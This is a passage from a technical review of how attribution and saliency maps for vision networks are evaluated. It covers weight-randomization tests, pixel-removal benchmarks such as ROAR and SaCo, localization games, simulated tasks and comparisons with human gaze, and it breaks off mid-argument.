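Parts of the image that strongly activate the last intact layer will also usually continue to dominate the output, and therefore the map, because strong signals tend to stay strong when they pass through random weights. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equal-sized groups of positive inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the large inputs raise the neuron's output, the small ones have only about a 3% chance of raising it by more.

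Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for its 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The map barely changed, which was correct because the network was still computing much the same thing.

The order of randomization can also explain results that seem to confirm a method, such as the one *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports for its new method.

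As the layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the shape of a sea lion disappeared from the maps before the fine edges did. The paper treats this gradual decay as evidence that the method does not rely on edges in the image. But the layers that detect edges were randomized last, so edges would probably outlast shapes either way.

Randomizing every layer, or starting from the bottom, avoids the problem of intact lower layers. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test from the top, from the bottom and on single layers, and found low correlations in all three. But even a completely random network passes some image structure forward, so a faithful map of it need not be noise.

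### Noise and the choice of similarity measure

A method can pass a randomization test by being noisy. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with the same average, SSIM reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore look perfectly sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues argue that this favors gradient maps, which are noisy in deep networks.

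They also found the reverse ranking in a different test. On three networks, they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But blurring gives methods that trace edges an advantage. Scoring an edge filter the same way would measure that advantage.

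The measures can also disagree about a single method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the final layers of VGG-16 and tested the attribution method SplitLRP. The maps from before and after randomization had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. By those two measures the maps had barely changed, but their SSIM was only between 0.45 and 0.56.

### Two revised tests

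*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two ways to reduce these problems. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them, which removes much of the noise in the maps. The gradient methods then looked much less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only part of the difference.

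Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and takes the relative increase:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network and $\hat e$ the map for the random one. The idea is that a random network's map should contain less order. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient on this test, the reverse of the 2018 result. A histogram does not record where the values are, so if randomizing the network moved the highlighted region from the dog to the lawn but kept the same values, $q$ would be zero.

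Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were, meaning whether their scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Efficient MPRT was more reliable than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but its reliability never exceeded 0.74 out of a perfect 1. Random maps, which should come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Every attribution method's maps, including those from guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so every method passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

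### Results on transformers

Researchers have since run randomization tests on agents that play Atari games and on vision transformers. Some of the transformer results show that a single measure can be misleading. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map. After full randomization, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map ignores the weights.

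The high cosine comes from comparing smooth maps that contain no negative values. For two unrelated maps whose values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, the cosine is $1/1.04$, or 0.96. Two such maps score as almost identical even if they mark entirely different places. Integrated gradients had a lower cosine, 0.628, but its values can be negative, so the lower cosine doesn't show that it is more sensitive to the weights than the built-in map.

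Other maps keep some of their structure. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomized all the weights of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. Maps from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation still had a Spearman correlation with the originals of 0.454 in absolute value, and a HOG similarity of 0.469. The method now sent relevance back through the network by very different routes, but the totals at the pixels still resembled the original map. The paper accepts that the map fails the test, since users see the map and not the routes.

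The same study includes KernelSHAP, a perturbation method that divides the image into patches of similar pixels and gives each patch a single value. The outlines of the patches come from the image alone, so they appear in the map whatever the model's weights are. A measure that responds to outlines, such as HOG, can therefore give two of these maps a high similarity score even if the patch values have changed.

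Papers that introduce new methods often use the test to support them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows example maps that degrade as the layers of a small transformer become random, which fits its conclusion that the method is sensitive to the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomization as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". This does not follow, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong region.

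### What passing and failing establish

If a map stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced with random values, it cannot show what the network learned from its training data, at least for that network and those images. This holds even for the digits in Yona and Greenfeld's argument, where the map may be correct. Someone looking for a fault in the trained network would see the same map whether or not the fault was there. But a method that fails this test on one task may still succeed on another, as guided backpropagation did with the photo pairs.

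Partial similarity is harder to judge and needs a baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, compared the maps of five random networks with each other and with a trained network's maps. The trained network's maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than those were to each other, so training had changed the maps more than the choice of random weights did. The study also compared each map with the input and found almost no similarity in their spatial patterns. An experimenter working with photos could make the same comparisons and also compare the maps with the outputs of an edge filter and a saliency model.

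Passing a randomization test shows only that the map depends on the weights. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights would produce a new map after every change, but its maps would be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues accept them as a yes-or-no check, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

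Maps that depend more on the learned weights don't reliably match the relevant region better either. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested five attribution methods on 11 networks, using photos of pets and chest X-rays in which people had outlined the animal or the diseased area. Networks first trained on a large image collection gave maps that depended more on the learned weights, but these maps did not consistently match the outlines better. The outlines may not match what the network used, but that doubt doesn't apply to Shah and colleagues' two-block images, where the gradient, which passed both 2018 tests, marked the meaningless block as well as the digit.

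## Benchmarks with image-only controls or known answers

Randomization tests can't establish whether a map marks the right places. Some benchmarks remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the model performs. Others use specially built images or networks for which the experimenter knows at least part of the right answer. The results depend heavily on which controls the researchers ran and how they replaced the removed pixels.

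### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average color of the dataset.
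3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the more useful information the map had found.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, but it helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing a network unfamiliar images. When Hooker and colleagues grayed out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such photos still reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels were enough to recognize most of the objects. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the altered photos.

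The test's two image-only controls are a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel edge filter. The table gives the accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Food-101 contains photos of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photos of bird species.

| Ranking used to remove pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
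| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| Squared SmoothGrad of gradients | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad of gradients | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than both controls on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of pixel removal, but their full results contain exceptions. Guided backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets with 10% of the pixels removed. It also beat the Sobel filter in several comparisons with up to half the pixels removed.

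The sign of the attributions probably explains much of why the three methods did worse than random removal. They ranked pixels from the most positive value to the most negative, so removing the top 90% left the most negative pixels, which also affect the score. Hooker and colleagues ran the opposite test too, in which they kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. With the gradient on ImageNet, accuracy was 67.63% when the top 10% of pixels remained, 66.75% when the bottom 10% remained, and about 63.5% when a random 10% remained, so both ends of the ranking were more informative than random pixels. When the researchers ranked pixels by squared value, which ignores sign, all three methods did slightly better than random removal. The worse-than-random result therefore applies to signed rankings and not to the absolute gradients that Simonyan and colleagues used for their maps.

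Squaring also matters in the two methods that did best. SmoothGrad averages the maps $g_1, \dots, g_J$ of noisy copies of an image, 15 in this case. Squared SmoothGrad averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. For each pixel, the two are related by

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j^2 = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \bar g^{\,2}$$

where $\bar g$ is the plain average. The plain average is small for many images, so the two methods give similar maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad keeps only $\bar g$ and did very badly. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02% after the removal of 90% of the pixels.

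Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad clearly beat both controls, but this doesn't settle whether they identified the pixels the network used. In the example images, they removed whole objects, while the other rankings removed pixels scattered over the photo. Scattered removal leaves a few pixels in every neighborhood, so a new network can roughly infer what was there, which it can't do when a solid block is missing. VarGrad's result in the opposite test fits this explanation. On ImageNet, keeping only its top 10% of pixels gave an accuracy of 53.38%, ten points lower than keeping a random 10%. This would be expected if a small solid patch reveals less about a photo than pixels sampled from all over it.

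A center blob or a saliency model would also remove solid blocks, often containing the main object, while the random ranking and the Sobel filter do not. ROAR therefore shows that the two methods find more than edges, but not whether they find more than a conspicuous object in the middle of the image.

### What retraining leaves out

The retrained network differs from the one that produced the map. If the original network recognized a bird by its beak, a network retrained on images without the beak can learn to use the wing. Its accuracy then stays high even though the map was right. Hooker and colleagues discuss this kind of redundancy and test several levels of removal partly because accuracy should drop once all the redundant information is gone.

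Their demonstration on artificial data shows a further difference between what a dataset contains and what a model uses. They gave a linear model 16 inputs, where input number $i$ was

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon$$

The label depends only on whether the number $z$ is positive. The weight $a_i$ is zero except for the first four inputs, so only those four carry information about $z$. A random disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16 inputs, and $\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. The researchers removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative inputs had been removed first, but with retraining it did not fall until the researchers began removing the informative inputs.

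Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for retraining. But the original model probably used the 12 inputs, because they reveal $\eta$, which a linear model can subtract from the four informative inputs. If so, removing the 12 breaks a calculation the original model relied on. The retrained model can do without them because it can learn to cancel $\eta$ using only the other four. ROAR correctly measures which inputs contain information about the label, but an auditor usually wants to know which inputs a particular model depends on.

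The shape of the removed area can also reveal what was there. A map that marks a bird precisely leaves a gray, bird-shaped hole, which a new network could learn to recognize by its outline. Rankings that trace outlines, including the Sobel filter's, may therefore look worse than they are. This effect can't have been large for squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad on these datasets, because accuracy still fell to around 10%.

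### Deletion and insertion scores

Most researchers skip the retraining and test the original network. In a deletion test, they replace pixels in order of attribution, from highest to lowest, and record the class score after each step. In an insertion test, they start with an image that contains only the replacement, or fill-in, and restore the real pixels in the same order. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after step $k$ of $n$, either score is approximately the area under the resulting curve:

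$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} S_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

This AUC differs from the one used for gaze. A good map has a low deletion score because the class score falls early, and a high insertion score because the class score rises early.

Random maps can score well on deletion tests because the network reacts to the damage that deletion does to the image. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten attribution methods with random maps on three vision transformers. On several standard removal scores, the random maps did about as well as the real ones and beat some methods designed for transformers. For one photo of a linnet, removing the first 30% of the image lowered the probability of the correct class by more than 0.9, whether the removal order came from an advanced method, a plain attention map or a random map. After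 that the curves were almost flat, so the order of the remaining 70% hardly mattered.

The order of removal also changed the ranking of the methods. Integrated gradients ranked best when the researchers removed the most important pixels first, and worst when they removed the least important first.

Wu and colleagues propose a score called SaCo that avoids piling one removal on another. They sort the pixels by attribution, divide them into ten equal groups, and gray out one group at a time while leaving the other nine intact. For every pair of groups, they check whether the group with more attribution also causes the larger fall in probability. With $s_i$ for the total attribution of group $i$, numbered from highest to lowest, the score is

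$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1, and graying them out lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group correctly ranks above the other two, which adds 3 and 5. The second wrongly ranks above the third, which subtracts 2. The score is $(3 + 5 - 2)/10 = 0.6$.

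A random map has an expected score of zero because each comparison is equally likely to go either way. On ImageNet, the best method, which combines attention with gradients across all layers, scored 0.46. Attention weights from the last layer alone scored 0.18, integrated gradients 0.16 and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation 0.01. The scores depend on the number of groups, and the best method's score fell to 0.37 with 20 groups.

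SaCo separates real maps from random ones, but this is a weak test. A blob in the center would also get a positive score on photos with the subject in the middle, since graying out the middle would lower the model's confidence the most. SaCo also underrates pixels close to the average color, because graying them out barely changes them.

### How the fill-in changes the ranking

There is no neutral way to remove part of an image, and the choice of what replaces it can decide which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, a standard network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photos. They compared 11 replacements, including random noise, single colors, local averages and versions that preserved some of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement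 to another, and it was similarly unstable with a vision transformer.

The linear model with three pixels, with weights 0.5, 2 and 3, shows why. Replacing the pixels with black one at a time lowers the score by 0.45, 0.40 and 0. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel changes the score by half its weight on average, which gives 0.25, 1 and 1.5. The first pixel therefore matters most when pixels are replaced with black and least when noise is added. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models with a fill-in of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages random masks weighted by the model's score) get the best possible deletion score. They find that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when uniform noise is added instead.

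Filling deleted pixels with black therefore favors attribution methods that multiply by brightness. By the same logic, blurring them should favor methods that follow contrast. A map made from the image alone can also follow brightness or contrast, so a good deletion score may come from a fill-in and an attribution method that share a bias toward the same visible feature.

Insertion scores gave a more stable ranking, but Picard and colleagues argue that the stability is misleading. At each step, they used the network's own features to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of fill-in, so the best-scoring methods make the image look normal again in the fewest steps.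 A map that restored a conspicuous object early might do this without showing what the network used in the intact photo.

They also found that the existing fill-ins that erased the most information produced the strangest images. The network often assigned a class with confidence even to an image that contained only fill-in. They propose computing, for each network, a fill-in image that brings the activity of its second-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise between erasing information and keeping images normal than the fixed fill-ins did, but removing information still made the images less normal.

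### Redrawing the removed region

Image generators can replace a region with realistic content, but they have their own biases. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw the 10% to 50% of patches with the highest attribution as the class the network ranked second. They credited a map only if the network then switched to that class. This excludes accidental changes, such as when the network classifies a damaged photo as a jigsaw puzzle.

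They compared this test with three standard ones that delete, blur or average the marked pixels. After rescaling the scores so that the methods ranged from 0 to 1, they measured the distance between random maps and the average real map:

| What replaces the marked pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average color | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
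| Redrawing as another class | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Using the average color barely separated real maps from random ones on an AlexNet that only had to tell cats from dogs. On a vision transformer, redrawing scored 0.57 and the average color 0.54, so redrawing lost nearly all its advantage. The score has to be read together with the curves because it measures absolute distance, and would also be high if random maps were much better than real ones.

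On the convolutional networks, the three standard tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while redrawing ranked Grad-CAM or a related method, FullGrad, first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefited from its scattered maps in the standard tests, because removing the pixels they mark turns photos into unnatural speckle. That is plausible, but redrawing has the opposite bias, toward compact maps. Stable Diffusion has trouble with isolated pixels, which is why the researchers worked with patches, and it can presumably draw another animal more easily in one large area than in many small ones. A map with a smooth blob over the center would give it such an area. The study's random maps are a poor control for that advantage because they are scattered too.

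Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between the top-ranked maps when their redrawing test and a standard one disagreed. Most preferred the map that the redrawing test ranked first. This is direct evidence only of plausibility, since the participants couldn't see what the network had used, though the researchers count it as support for faithfulness too.

A generator can put back what the experimenter meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes huskies by the snow around them. If a faithful map marks the snow and the experimenter removes it, a generator that fills the gap to match its surroundings will paint more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the faithful map fails the test. Cohen and colleagues reduce this risk by asking the generator for a different class, but the generator may still draw the new animal and keep the snow.

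### Maps made by searching for a high score

By 2026, the best insertion scores came from methods that search for them. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divided each photo into 64 regions. A greedy search starts from an empty image and tries every remaining region, adds the one that raises the class score most, and repeats. This takes about 4,000 runs of the model per photo. Their own method, TRACE, first looks for a good set of eight regions by sampling sets at random, keeping the best and sampling more like them. The greedy search then ranks the rest. On photos that ResNet-101 classified correctly, the scores were:

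| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 |

Such a search uses the model directly, so its result is not an image-only map. But it optimizes nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures, so a high score mostly confirms that the search worked. On 100 photos with a different model, the greedy search alone scored 0.839. Starting it from a random set of regions lowered the score only to about 0.825, and starting from the best of 32 random sets raised it to 0.846. Quite different starting regions can therefore lead to similar scores. Several sets of regions may each be enough for the model to name the class, and the test can't show which of them the model relied on when it saw the whole photo.

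Gu and colleagues also applied their masks to questions about images where two models had wrongly judged whether an object was present. Keeping only the regions that TRACE selected corrected 255 of 270 answers for one model and 288 of 300 for the other. But TRACE tries up to 160 masks per question, and each question has only two possible answers, so some masks might correct an answer by chance. The best of 160 random masks would be a fair control. Even with that control, a mask that corrects an answer shows what can change the answer, which may differ from what caused the error.

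### The pointing game and the center point

Localization tests compare a map with an outline or box that people have drawn around the object. In the pointing game, the map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object named by the class, and its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

A related score, intersection over union, compares the object's pixels with the same number of top pixels from the map. It is the area the two sets share divided by the total area they cover together.

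A point at the center of the image scores a hit whenever the object covers it. If that happens in 70% of a test's photos, the center point scores 70% without any model, and an attribution method's score of 72% is very little evidence. In Tsotsos and colleagues' tests, always choosing the center did almost as well as the best saliency model. Reporting the center point's accuracy requires only the object outlines. The highest point on a saliency model's map is the natural next control, because it can also land on a conspicuous object near the edge.

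The test becomes harder for both controls if the experimenter keeps only photos in which the object doesn't cover the center and another labeled object is present. If the two objects don't overlap, a point that stays the same for both can hit only one of them, so it can't score above 50% when both are tested. This repeats the Grad-CAM paper's dog-and-cat comparison over a whole dataset.

A perfect score on a benchmark with human-drawn outlines shows only that a map marks the expected object. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) describes a model that should recognize baseball bats but may rely on the presence of a hitter and a glove instead. If it does, a faithful map scores lower for leaving out the bat than a map that marks it. The people who draw the outlines assume that the model works correctly, but one of the main reasons to make a map is to find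 out whether it does.

### Grids of several classes

Placing several photos side by side gives each class its own location, and it removes the advantage of every image-only map at once. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used the grid pointing game, or GridPG. They arranged four photos of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only photos that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they measured the share of positive attribution $A^+$ that fell on the right photo $x_i$:

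$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores ¼. An image-only map also averages ¼, because it stays the same whichever class the experimenter asks about and its four shares add up to 1. If a saliency model put 70% of its map on a bright parrot in one corner, it would score 0.7 for the parrot but only 0.1 on average for the other three classes. Conspicuousness, center bias and blur can't raise the overall average, so any clear excess over ¼ must come from the vision model.

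Rao and colleagues tested two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. When gradient-based methods computed maps at the level of pixels, positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photo as inside it. Grad-CAM did well, but it explains only the last part of the network, after the earlier layers have separated the objects. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when the researchers applied them at the same late layer. Grad-CAM's reputation may therefore come partly from being used at a layer where the task is easier.

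Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped. With a wide enough blur, integrated gradients outperformed Grad-CAM on VGG-11, even though integrated gradients explained the whole network. The blur averages positive and negative values before the negative ones are discarded, so noise cancels and a small surplus of positive evidence becomes visible. Blurring greatly improved gradient times input on VGG-11, but not consistently on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalization, which recenters the signals between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentering scrambles the signs that the blur relies on.

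A map can lose points on GridPG for marking features that did affect the model's score. In one grid, two photos showed different breeds of dog, and features of the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed, so marking both dogs was correct.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, DiFull, in which they changed the network to process each of the four photos separately and give each its own output. The other three photos cannot affect that output, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong. They also put photos of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that mark every instance of that class.

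Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull than on GridPG. It marked both copies, though only one could affect the output, because it averages the gradient over the whole grid and then applies the same weights everywhere. Gradient-based methods, including guided backpropagation, were nearly perfect, but this was almost guaranteed because the gradient is zero wherever no connection exists. A good DiFull score shows that a method avoids marking regions that are not connected to the output. Neither test checks which part of the correct photo a map marks, so a map could still mark the brightest part of the parrot while the network used the shape of its beak.

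### Simulated tasks with known rules

Kim and colleagues went further and controlled what the network learned. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. They labeled the images by a rule, trained a network until it followed the rule almost perfectly, and checked this with images that differed in only one object. There were seven rules:

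| Rule | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Simple 1 | Whether the large box is present |
| Simple 2 | Whether the letter is A or B |
| Complex 1 | Whether both boxes are present |
| Complex 2 | The large box if the small box is present, otherwise the letter |
| Complex 3 | The small box if the large box is present, otherwise the letter |
| Complex 4 | The letter if the small box is present, otherwise the large box |
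| Complex 5 | The letter if the large box is present, otherwise the small box |

The correct map for an image can change with the rule, even though what stands out in the image stays the same. Because the positions are random, a map that always highlights the center is also useless.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of attribution on the relevant objects and counted more than half as a success. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. When the image also contained an object that the network did not need for the label, part of the attribution moved to that object. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of objects under both simple rules.

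All the methods did worse under the complex rules. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT barely reached one half on average, and the methods sometimes put more attribution on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination for any complex rule. The maps from integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule. In one image, the large box looked most important even for a network that used only the letter. Someone with only these maps could not have worked out which rule the network followed.

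The results were similar for two larger networks. Networks trained to resist small changes to the input gave better gradient maps under the simple rules, but these maps also got worse under the complex rules. When the backgrounds were photos of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell far below one half, even under the simple rules.

A threshold of one half cannot replace an image-only control, because the objects differ in size. In an image that contains only the two boxes, the large box has 100 white pixels and the small one has 16. When the rule is about the large box, the unprocessed image, used as an attribution map, puts 86% of its brightness on the relevant object and passes. If the rule were about the small box, the same map would score 14% and fail. SMERF does include random maps and an edge detector as controls, and comparing against them matters most when the relevant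 object is also the largest.

Some correct answers depend on an object's absence. When both boxes are required and only one is present, the network answers "no" because of the missing box, which has no location in the image. In these cases, SMERF scores a map as correct if it focuses on no object. It can penalize attribution on the letter, but it can't test whether a method shows that the missing box decided the answer.

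### When only the background separates the classes

Salience and relevance conflict most clearly when a conspicuous object is irrelevant. Kim and colleagues describe earlier benchmarks made by cutting an object out of one photo and pasting it onto the background of another. If the labels are "forest" and "kitchen" and the same dogs appear equally often in both scenes, a network can learn the task only from the background. A faithful map then marks the trees or the cupboards, while a saliency model will usually mark the dog, as will a center blob if the dog is in the middle.

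Integrated gradients can mark the dog too, because its usual black reference differs from the photo wherever the photo is bright. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue in *GANMEX* that the reference should instead come from the class the experimenter wants to compare against. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of why a photo shows an apple and not an orange should concern color. With a black reference, shape gets credit as well, because a black image lacks both the apple's shape and its color.

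Their method uses an image generator to find a realistic picture $\tilde x$ that is close to the original $x$ but belongs to the other class $t$:

$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\big(\|x - \tilde x\| - \log R(\tilde x) - \log S_t(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the probability that the picture is realistic, and $S_t$ is the classifier's probability for the other class. For a dog in a forest, the ideal reference would be the same dog in a kitchen. The difference $x_i - \tilde x_i$ would then be zero over the dog, so integrated gradients would give the dog zero attribution, however much it stood out.

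The improvement brings a new risk, because the map now depends heavily on the generator. Subtracting the kitchen picture from the forest picture would also mark the background, without any gradients. Shih and colleagues tie the generator to the classifier under study by including the classifier in the generator's training, and they report that references made without this step failed randomization tests. An experimenter can check how much the gradients add by scoring the difference between the two pictures as a separate map.

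The background test also requires that the classifier ignore the object, which the experimenter should confirm by swapping the dogs and measuring how much the classifier's scores change. If a few dogs appeared mostly in kitchens, the classifier may have learned to use them, and a map that marks them would be partly right.

### Displays with one odd item

Vision scientists often use displays in which one item differs from many identical ones, such as a red bar among green bars. These displays are better controlled than photographs. All the items have the same size and the same amount of edge, and the experimenter can put the odd one anywhere. An edge filter or a center blob therefore can't pick it out, but a saliency model can, at least when the difference is in color or orientation.

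Finding the odd item therefore tests salience. To test relevance instead, an experimenter could print a different letter on every bar and ask a model to read the letter on one particular green bar. If the map still highlights the red bar, either the attribution method or the model is following what stands out. The model's answer distinguishes the two cases, because a model that reads only the red bar will give the wrong letter. The experimenter can then ask about the red bar, for which the saliency model's map and the correct map coincide. The difference in a method's success between the two questions measures how much that success depends on the target being conspicuous.

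Deep saliency models often miss the odd item in such displays, so the Itti-Koch-Niebur model or DINO's attention map is a better control.

### Which benchmarks include a saliency model

None of the main comparisons in these benchmarks includes a saliency model from vision science. This omission matters less for some of the benchmarks, because their designs already rule out an advantage for conspicuous regions.

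| Benchmark | Control without the model under study | How a saliency model could score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Random ranking, Sobel filter | Possibly well, by removing whole objects |
| SaCo | Random map | Above zero if the main object stands out |
| Redrawing as another class | Random map | Possibly well, by marking one compact area |
| Pointing game | Center point, if the experimenter adds one | Well on photos with one conspicuous object |
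| GridPG and DiFull | Expected score of a uniform map | 25% on average, like any image-only map |
| SMERF | Random map, edge detector | Well only where the relevant object stands out |

Gu and colleagues used random regions only to start a search that relies on the model, so the regions aren't an image-only control. The gap matters most for ROAR, because squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad are well regarded for beating a random ranking and an edge filter on it. Running the same test with a center blob, GBVS and DeepGaze II would show how much of the two methods' lead comes from finding the main object in a photo.

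## Comparisons with human gaze that include saliency models

Studies that compare models with people often include the saliency models that the benchmarks leave out. Researchers record where people look while answering a question, describing a photo or searching for an object, then score the model's map and a saliency model's map by how closely each matches where people looked. In several of these studies, a map made without the model under study matched human gaze better than the model's own map did.

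### Answering questions about photos

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps for questions about photos. Crowdworkers saw a blurred photo, a question and the correct answer, and sharpened as few regions as they could while still letting someone else answer the question. They sharpened the floor when the question was about the type of surface, and the player and racket when it was about the game. A second group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photos, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything a person needed.

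Das and colleagues compared these maps with the attention maps of two question-answering networks, one of which produced three maps per question. They reduced every map to a 14-by-14 grid and computed rank correlations over 1,374 question-photo pairs.

| Map | Correlation with all human maps | After removing center-like human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.623 | not given |
| Judd's saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
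| Center blob | 0.458 | zero or less for every map, by selection |
| Best attention map | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Other three attention maps | 0.246 to 0.256 | 0.038 to 0.062 |
| Random | 0.000 | not given |

Judd's model had no access to the questions, yet its maps matched people almost twice as well as the best attention map did. Even the center blob beat all four attention maps. The blob correlated at 0.877 with the Judd maps, so much of the saliency model's success may have come from its bias toward the center.

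To remove the effect of center bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central blob. The best attention map then beat the saliency model, and they concluded that attention maps made for the question match people better once center bias is discounted.

The filter makes this result hard to interpret because it keeps only the cases in which the center blob fails, then tests a close relative of the blob on them. Rearranging the formula for partial correlation shows the size of the handicap. For a human map $H$, a Judd map $J$ and the center blob $C$,

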